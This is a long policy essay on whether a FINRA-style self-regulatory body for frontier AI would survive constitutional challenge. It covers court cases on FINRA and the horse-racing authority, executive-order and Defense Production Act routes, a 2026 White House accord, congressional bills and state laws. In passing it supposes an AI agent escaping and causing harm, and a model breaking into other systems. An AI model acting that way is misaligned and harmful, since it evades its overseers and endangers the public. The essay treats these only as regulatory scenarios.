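The most important case about FINRA involves Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City. In 2019 FINRA accused Alpine of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022 a hearing panel expelled Alpine and ordered it to stop the violations and pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine appealed within FINRA and, that October, sued in federal court.

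In April 2023, while the internal appeal was pending, FINRA opened a second, expedited case against Alpine. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that FINRA had determined that Alpine violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and charged customers over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions. An expulsion in the expedited case would have taken effect immediately.

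Alpine's lawyers argued that if FINRA is private, Congress has given it too much government power with too little oversight, according to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*. If FINRA is instead part of the government, they argued, it has to follow the constitutional rules for government bodies, including those on appointing officials.

In November 2024, all three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel agreed to stop FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business, and the court thought that a review afterwards "will almost always be too little too late". It found that Alpine would probably win on its private nondelegation claim, but said it was not questioning expulsions that the SEC had already affirmed.

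According to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024), the court did not decide whether FINRA's hearing officers need a government appointment, or whether firms facing penalties have a right to a jury. The court suggested in a footnote that barring an individual might be different from expelling a firm, because a barred broker can find other work while appealing. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole fast-track case because he thought FINRA's general approach to investigation and enforcement violated the doctrine.

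FINRA then changed its rules so that a fast-track expulsion has to wait for the SEC. Alpine still wanted a broader ruling and asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) reports that the Justice Department opposed the request, calling the case an "especially poor vehicle for review" because Alpine had already won relief on private nondelegation. The Court denied the request in June 2025.

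Back in the trial court, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the suit on 23 April 2026. She reasoned that FINRA is a private body under the SEC's control, because the SEC can change any of its rules and review any of its disciplinary decisions. She ruled for FINRA on seven of Alpine's eight claims, including the appointments, due process and First Amendment claims. She said the eighth, about jury trials, belonged in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

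Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal to the D.C. Circuit, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Alpine has also challenged FINRA's decision before the SEC. In a July 2025 brief, it complained that FINRA had denied it due process (Alpine Securities, 2025).

Howell's decision is encouraging for anyone designing an AI regulator, but it does not bind other courts. It also depends on how much power the SEC has over FINRA, so a regulator whose supervisor had less power over it could not rely on the decision.

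### The horse-racing cases

Courts have disagreed more sharply about the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, which the FTC supervises. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit appeals court objected that the FTC could not question the Authority's choices, including those about horseshoes. Congress then amended the law, and all three appeals courts that have since considered the Authority's rule-making have accepted it, so that power is no longer the main problem.

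They disagree about enforcement. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional, because it could investigate people, search their property, fine them and sue them without asking the FTC first. The FTC can review a penalty later, but the penalty normally applies in the meantime. Duncan, who wrote the opinion, described a veterinarian who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer, and the vet received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. The FTC declined to review the case.

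Duncan compared the Authority to a group of car enthusiasts whom a city allows to stop speeding drivers and hand out tickets. He reasoned that the enthusiasts would be enforcing the law even if the mayor could cancel a ticket.

The Sixth Circuit, which includes Kentucky, had upheld the same powers in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority "yields to FTC supervision", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The court relied on the FTC's power to review penalties afresh and to write rules limiting the Authority's investigations. Duncan replied that the FTC cannot use a regulation to take over work Congress gave to someone else.

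Duncan is probably right that an agency cannot rewrite a statute, but Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring the supervisor's approval in the text of an AI law.

The disagreement may not last. By July the Fifth Circuit had put its ruling on hold, and the losing states in the Sixth Circuit case had asked the Supreme Court to intervene, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026). The Authority planned to ask as well. The Eighth Circuit had sided with the Sixth in 2024, but the Supreme Court told the Eighth to reconsider, and it had not yet ruled again.

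### What the supervisor would need

Duncan's argument about later review could seem to imply that FINRA is unconstitutional too, since FINRA opens thousands of investigations without asking the SEC. He avoided that conclusion by listing powers that the SEC has and the FTC lacks. The SEC can investigate and punish brokers itself, take away FINRA's power to enforce its rules, and remove FINRA's directors for cause. Only the SEC can bring civil suits to enforce the securities laws. Duncan expressed no opinion on whether these powers make FINRA constitutional, but Congress would be unwise to give fewer of them to the agency that supervises an AI regulator.

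Thomas would give his supervisor most of these powers, partly because he thinks letting only the SRO enforce the rules would raise a nondelegation problem. But his plan to let only the board remove its own members conflicts with the Fifth Circuit's list. Congress could let the supervisor remove a board member for serious misconduct and let that member challenge the removal in court. This would make the board slightly less independent but leave the SRO less vulnerable to a lawsuit.

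The board's membership could create a separate due process problem. In the horse-racing case, racing associations argued that the Authority violated due process by letting self-interested people regulate their competitors, the Supreme Court's objection in *Carter Coal*. The Fifth Circuit rejected this claim largely because the statute keeps people with a financial interest in the horses off the Authority's board. An AI regulator with Google and OpenAI executives on its board could not use that defense. FINRA has survived with industry governors on its board, but it has thousands of members, so a governor is much less likely to be ruling on a direct rival. Keeping industry governors out of cases about competitors would therefore reduce the constitutional risk as well as bias.

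### Morgan's case against FINRA itself

Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, thinks that no such adjustment would be enough. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, relies on the Constitution's Appointments Clause rather than on private nondelegation. His argument has four parts:

1. Anyone who uses real executive power must hold office under the Appointments Clause. The president normally nominates such officers and the Senate confirms them, though Congress can allow simpler appointments for junior ones.
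2. FINRA uses executive power when it examines firms, enforces the securities laws and writes rules.
3. Nobody appointed FINRA's officials in this way.
4. FINRA is therefore unconstitutional, and an AI regulator built like it would be too.

Nobody disputes that FINRA chooses its own officials. Howell rejected the second premise, at least for decisions to exclude a firm from the industry. She wrote that the SEC exercises that power and may do so on FINRA's recommendation. She described the law fairly, but her description doesn't fit FINRA's daily work well, because the SEC never sees most of the cases that end in a settlement.

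The first premise is the weakest under current law, because courts have not applied the Appointments Clause to private organisations. In *Lebron*, a 1995 case about Amtrak, the Supreme Court explained when a corporation counts as part of the government. Congress must have created it by a special law to serve government purposes, and the government must keep permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Duncan applied this test to the horse-racing Authority and found it private. Howell found FINRA private too, and noted that its predecessor began in 1939 without government intervention.

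Morgan has some legal support. Walker thought FINRA's hearing officers were nearly identical to the SEC's in-house judges, who need a proper appointment. In 2007 the Justice Department argued that the Appointments Clause covers people with significant and continuing government authority even if they work for a private employer. Duncan replied that only the Supreme Court could adopt that view in place of its own test. The justices who decided *Trump v. Slaughter* might be willing to do so. Morgan's foundation has made the same argument about FINRA in a brief in another case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

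Morgan would say that the current test lets Congress avoid the Appointments Clause by giving the president's work to a private company. Duncan answers that the private nondelegation doctrine prevents this, because the company must still work under an agency. That seems right for decisions the agency really controls, but less convincing if the agency approves everything without reviewing it.

The *Lebron* test also affects how Congress should set up an AI regulator. Recognising an existing private body, as Thomas suggested with the Frontier Model Forum, would be safer than creating a corporation by statute. The horse-racing Authority's founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the law recognising it. Thomas also suggested that Congress might name the first independent governors. This would probably not make the body governmental, because a single round of appointments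 would not give Congress permanent control. Still, having a private committee select the governors would give opponents fewer grounds for a challenge.

### The complaint about accountability

Many conservatives object to SROs even if courts accept them. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published a piece that called for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies and described them as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". Critics argue that voters can punish a president for what an agency does but have no similar power over a private board.

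Frank Black's case shows why the complaint attracts sympathy. Black, who has worked in finance since 1971, has spent 14 years fighting a fine and a lifetime ban over 16 personal emails that his firm did not preserve. This account comes from his lawyers, in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* (2026), and FINRA might describe it differently. They say the judge agreed with them about FINRA's structure. But Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Finra Sidestep Broker Challenge as Judge Defers to 4th Cir* (2026) reports that he dismissed the suit in March because he lacked jurisdiction, so the case did not settle whether that structure is constitutional. Black has to continue in an appeals court.

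Joseph Hoefer cites Alpine's case to argue for early government review of serious penalties, which he calls "what keeps private expertise from becoming private government". Early review would have helped Alpine, but it does not answer a separate criticism by Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers. Kennedy told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best", because the SEC works from a record produced under FINRA's own procedures, with fewer chances than in court to present contrary evidence.

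An AI supervisor could answer this objection more easily than the SEC can. If a lab disputed a test result, government testers at CAISI could rerun the test and get their own evidence instead of relying on the SRO's account.

### Frazier's conditions

Kevin Frazier takes a position between Morgan's and Thomas's. In the abstract of his paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things* (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026), he calls the case for giving substantial power to private experts serious but incomplete. He says its supporters may not fully acknowledge that self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers.

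In his August article for the Cato Institute, Frazier set out conditions that would make the constitutional problem manageable. Private bodies could do research, write standards, test models and audit labs. Any decision to compel disclosure, punish a lab, suspend a model or exclude a company would have to come from a federal agency or wait for "prompt and independent agency review". Congress would set the agency's deadlines in advance, send appeals against exclusion to a single federal court, and decide whether a lab could release its model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

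Those conditions fit the court rulings well and would allow nearly everything Hassabis wants in the voluntary phase. Hoefer thinks the constitutional question becomes serious once membership becomes compulsory. Frazier likewise thinks that the more power a body has over unwilling companies, the more public control it needs.

The condition about disclosure is the easiest to overlook. A compulsory review starts with a demand for the model, and perhaps for its training records, and the Fifth Circuit objected to a private body issuing subpoenas as well as fines. Congress could require every frontier developer to hand over the same materials before a release, which would leave the private body with little to decide. If testers wanted more, they could ask the supervisor to demand it.

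### A refused launch

Suppose a hypothetical lab, Northgate, plans to release a model on 1 March. On 26 February the private body refuses to approve it because testers have found a jailbreak. The supervisor takes 20 days to review the case and decides on 18 March that the jailbreak is minor. By then a competitor has released a similar model and signed up several of the customers Northgate wanted.

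| If the refusal... | Can Northgate launch on 1 March? | Likely view of the D.C. Circuit | Likely view of the Fifth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect at once | No | Doubtful, especially if Northgate has no other product | Unconstitutional |
| Waits for the supervisor | Only if Congress allows launches during the review | Constitutional | Constitutional, if the supervisor also controls the investigation |
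| Is only advice | Yes | Constitutional | Constitutional |

If the refusal takes effect at once, Northgate can argue that the supervisor's decision on 18 March came too late, as Alpine did about the SEC. The body's lawyers would answer that Alpine faced the loss of its whole business, while Northgate lost one launch and can still sell its older models. That might persuade the D.C. Circuit, which limited its ruling to fast-track expulsions. The argument would be much weaker if Northgate were a start-up with no other products. The Sixth Circuit might uphold the refusal in either case, because the supervisor could review it afresh.

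If a refusal has no effect until the supervisor acts, the private body has only made a recommendation. Northgate might still miss its launch date. If Congress bans the release of any frontier model until the supervisor approves it, Northgate has to wait until 18 March anyway. But Congress and a public official have imposed that delay, which is much safer constitutionally because who stops a launch matters more than how long the company waits.

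Congress could shorten the wait by requiring the body to report by the 20th day of a 30-day review, leaving the supervisor ten days to decide. It would also have to say what happens if the supervisor misses the deadline. When the SEC misses its deadline on a FINRA rule, the rule takes effect. If an AI body's refusal also took effect by default, a private decision would block a product without any official's agreement. In *Consumers' Research* the Supreme Court stressed that the FCC had "a chance to review" the projections, so the opportunity to review a refusal might be enough even if the supervisor missed the deadline, but a lawsuit would be likely. Letting the model launch after a missed deadline would reduce the legal risk but increase the physical danger, so the supervisor would need enough staff to make missed deadlines rare.

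If the refusal is only advice, Northgate can launch on 1 March and explain why it disagrees. A bad grade might still stop sales without any legal order. Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026) describes a suit against FINRA in which Boustead Securities made a similar argument. The firm claimed that a public complaint from FINRA can immediately cut a firm off from the market before the SEC has acted. The Supreme Court gave some support to this kind of argument when it noted that the telecom projections had no legal or practical effect until the FCC acted.

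Northgate would probably still lose such a case. Private reviewers criticise products every day without using government power, and customers can ignore a bad review. Northgate's claim would be stronger if Congress barred federal agencies from buying any model with a failing grade, because the private body would then decide which models the government could buy. The supervisor should have to confirm a failing grade before such a ban applied.

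If testers found that Northgate's model could help an amateur make a pathogen, they could call the supervisor, and an official could order a temporary hold the same day while the full review continued. The private body would therefore not need an exception for emergencies.

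## Creating the body by order or by statute, and what became of the draft

A government official can put a temporary hold on a dangerous model only if a law gives her that power, and a president cannot make that law himself. He can issue an executive order directing federal agencies to use the powers they already have. He can also invite AI companies to form a standards body and have the government work with it, but he cannot make a company join, pay fees or accept a failing test result.

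### What an order could do

Thomas describes a process that could start without Congress, in which the companies would form a "proto-SRO" to write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI. Once CAISI approved the guidelines, the government could make following them a condition of selling AI to federal agencies.

The SEC would have been poorly suited to overseeing a body created by executive order. The Securities Exchange Act lets it supervise stock exchanges, clearing agencies and associations of broker-dealers, and a president cannot add AI companies to that list. If Trump had ordered the body to report to the SEC, the commissioners could have read its reports but would have had no legal power to approve its rules or hear appeals. The Commerce Department would have been better suited, because the department's CAISI already had testing agreements with the labs.

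Government purchasing is probably the strongest tool available to a president acting alone. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) predicts that the June order will put new technical requirements into federal contracts, because the order makes civilian agencies adopt AI-based cyber defences. But a lab with few federal customers could ignore such conditions, and courts may object to conditions that have little to do with the purchase. Several appeals courts blocked President Biden's 2021 order requiring federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. A safety test for the model the government is buying would be much easier to defend.

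An order also lasts only as long as the sitting president wants it to. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers that trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. A lab deciding whether to spend years building tests with a body created by order would have to consider that a president could revoke that order too.

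| | Executive order alone | Agreement under the Defense Production Act | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Volunteers, and companies that want federal contracts | Companies that sign | Every company the law covers |
| Whether rules bind a lab | Only through a contract | Only while the lab stays in the agreement | Yes, once the supervisor approves them |
| Antitrust protection | None | A defence in court for agreed actions | Whatever Congress grants |
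| Effect on state AI laws | None | None | Congress can override them |
| Who can end it | Any later president | The government, or the companies by leaving | Congress |

### How a Defense Production Act agreement works

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. Presidents mostly use it to push government orders to the front of a factory's queue, but section 708 has a different purpose. It lets competitors cooperate on national defence with some protection from antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used it in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic, and in 2025 Trump told the Energy Department to use it with nuclear fuel companies. Thomas suggests it for an AI body but does not go through the procedure, which would run roughly as follows:

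1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so AI-driven attacks on banks or power grids would fit easily.
2. The official gets the attorney general's permission to consult the companies. The attorney general must first consult the chairman of the FTC.
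3. The official announces a meeting at least seven days ahead and chairs it, and the government keeps a full transcript. The meeting is normally open to the public, but the official can close it to discuss secrets.
4. The companies and the government settle a text. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary for national defence, and the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose.
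5. The agreement takes effect for up to five years and can be renewed. The attorney general and the FTC monitor how the companies carry it out.

Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sign an agreement to give the body each new frontier model 30 days before release, and a customer sues them for jointly delaying their products. Each company can defend itself by proving that the agreement called for the wait and that the company followed the required procedures. It would have no such defence if the three had also used their meetings to fix prices.

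The same protection could in principle cover Hassabis's coordinated slowdown, but only if the agreement explicitly provided for it. The attorney general would also find it much harder to conclude that no option less harmful to competition would work. Politics would be another obstacle, since the administration had already scorned the labs' request for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who was suspicious of companies asking for such exemptions, would have to be consulted, though he could not veto the agreement.

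The procedure can be fairly quick. FEMA held its public meeting in May 2020, and its agreement took effect that August. At that pace, an order signed in late August 2026 could have produced an AI agreement by about the end of November, within Hassabis's year-end target, though the body would still have needed staff, money and tests.

Section 708 solves the antitrust problem but does not make membership mandatory. A lab that failed a test could leave the agreement and release its model anyway, unless another law stopped it.

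### The August framework and the draft order

Officials first finished the voluntary testing framework that Trump had requested in a June order. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would come to the White House the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. That was almost exactly the order's 60-day deadline.

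Fortune reported that a model under review would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limited access even for the developer's employees. If so, the framework would restrict a lab's internal use of a new model for up to 30 days, though the lab could use the model freely before submitting it.

Developers of open-weight models did not know whether they could submit their models. Some feared that customers would switch to closed models that looked "government-approved". In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) noted that the large companies had read the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

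On 27 August The Information reported that a draft order for the new regulator had circulated inside the administration in recent weeks and then stalled. Two people who had seen a draft said it called for an SRO for companies that produce state-of-the-art models. This suggests that officials wanted a private association rather than a new government agency, a question Bloomberg had left open in July. On 28 August Hess described the planned body as a public-private organisation that would supervise the release of models.

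An order could not have given the body as much power as "supervise" may suggest. Without a statute, it could have blocked a release only if the lab had agreed to let it, or if officials had enforced its decision with an existing power such as export controls. Such enforcement would have made it hard for labs to refuse to join. It would also have kept the main fault of the June interventions, because a company's right to sell its product would still have depended on whether an official was willing to send a letter.

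It is clearer who opposed the draft than exactly why it stalled. On 2 September, Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* reported that the administration was still debating the FINRA-like body. The Commerce Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy were competing for influence over AI policy, though a White House spokesperson called this "fake news". David Sacks, who had earlier seen merit in Hassabis's idea, told G20 ministers that he opposed a new regulatory body because "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI.

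The administration was also urging other governments at the summit not to create new organisations to oversee AI development, so announcing one in Washington the same week would have been awkward. Sacks's remarks suggest that the people who had once liked the distinction between an industry body and a government regulator no longer found it persuasive, though an official might have used it to defend the announcement.

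### Trump's answer in September

On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He blamed efforts to limit the technology on a "SICK conspiracy". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

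His remark about Anthropic amounts to a defence of the June interventions, the kind of decisions that Bessent's SRO plan was meant to replace with published standards. Trump has little reason to hand such decisions to a board he cannot dismiss if he considers his own judgement the safeguard.

His staff had been working on the opposite assumption. Three days after the post, *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026), republished from the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails. So the draft was part of a sustained effort, and the officials behind it had either failed to persuade Trump or had not yet tried. By 25 September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with that of Chinese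 leader Xi Jinping.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is breaking into other systems.
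2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Only the third layer involves anyone outside the company. The accord has no common rulebook, supervisor or penalty, and Trump called it "morally binding". If each lab hires its own auditor, the accord will also repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

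The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which is how an SRO might begin. Trump's signature does not by itself protect those meetings from antitrust suits, but Section 708 could if the government took the required steps.

The accord also mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President JD Vance said at the event that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The executive order Trump signed that day only replaced the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and did not create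 a regulator.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 8 November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. This weakens Thomas's interim plan, in which the same officials would approve the industry's tests. If they approved a lax test, or rejected one that suited Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether the reason was technical or political. Congress could at least require the officials to publish their reasons.

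By early December 2026, Trump was not known to have signed an order creating the SRO, and Congress had not passed a law to create one. The last direct news of the plan came on 2 September, when officials were still debating it. Since then Trump has rejected new guardrails and chosen the accord. The administration has probably shelved the plan, though it has not announced this and could revive the draft after another serious incident.

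### The bills in Congress

Two days after Trump signed the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. They argued that the order was insufficient and that lasting rules had to come from Congress. Their draft applies mainly to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have to publish risk frameworks, disclose what their models can do and report safety incidents.

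The draft would also give CAISI a permanent legal basis and the power to develop standards and oversee outside auditors. As Akin Gump describes it, the draft includes neither an SRO nor a power to block releases. But it would create much of the supervisor that Thomas wants, and Congress could add an industry body later. This sequence has an advantage over the Bessent plan, because the government would have experienced supervisors before the industry body existed.

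The draft soon drew objections from both parties. A House Democratic commission on AI said it did not support the text in its current form. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, worried that it did too little to protect innovation. Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced it as a bill. Time is short, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The duty of care that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating could work with an SRO, though none of the reported terms mention one. Congress could let courts presume that a lab had taken reasonable care if it followed the SRO's rules. Labs would then have a strong reason to join a voluntary body, and would know in advance what reasonable care meant. A lax rule could protect a careless lab from liability, so the presumption should apply only to rules that the supervisor had approved, and a victim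 should be able to rebut it.

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills in the House and Senate to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found a broader willingness to regulate in mid-September but no quick way to pass a law.

The Democrats' gains in November's midterm elections may change that. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a compulsory SRO needs either his consent or many Republican votes against him.

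### State laws and the price of pre-emption

Labs already have to follow state laws on frontier AI, and a federal body created by order would not change that. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

If an AI agent at a large lab escaped and caused harm serious enough to be reportable under both California's and New York's laws, the lab would have to tell New York within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and California within 15 days. If the lab had joined a voluntary federal body, it would probably have to report to that body too. In Illinois it would also need an independent audit every year from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

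Some of this duplication is easy to remove without overriding state law. California can already accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois could accept an audit by the federal body's evaluators. But a private body's guideline might not count as a federal rule, which is another reason to have a government agency adopt the guideline.

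Congress could instead override the state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. FINRA's history suggests that an SRO can work without it, although overlapping rules are a burden and AI companies have less patience for them than brokers did. States licensed brokers and policed fraud alongside NASD from the start, and Congress did not override large parts of state securities regulation until 1996, 58 years after the Maloney Act. Even then, it left the states free to prosecute fraud.

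Nobody has reported that the Bessent plan would have pre-empted state AI laws, and an executive order could not have done so. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court, but only a court or Congress can set them aside. The White House also wanted Congress to override state laws without creating any new regulator, according to an automated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), part of a database of AI policy documents. Bessent's plan would have departed from that position by creating a new body.

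Pre-emption that offers little in return has proved very hard to pass. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House draft offers a more balanced trade, giving labs one set of rules in exchange for federal duties and audits. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not general laws or laws on how people use AI. Scalise wanted broader pre-emption.

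An SRO could make the trade more attractive to both sides. The labs could accept compulsory membership in exchange for escaping three or more sets of state rules, and states would have less reason to object if a working federal regulator replaced their own laws. But the SRO's rules would need to take effect soon after pre-emption began. If Congress passed such a law on 1 March 2027 and the SRO's first rule took 28 months, as FINRA's rule on older customers did, the rule would take effect in July 2029. Three years of pre-emption starting on the day the law passed would end in March 2030. For most of that time, the labs would be free of state rules without having to follow the SRO's.

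The House draft partly avoids this gap because it puts the main duties in the statute itself. A law that leaves those duties to an SRO should keep the state laws in force until the SRO's first binding rules replace them. The labs would then have a reason to help write the rules quickly.
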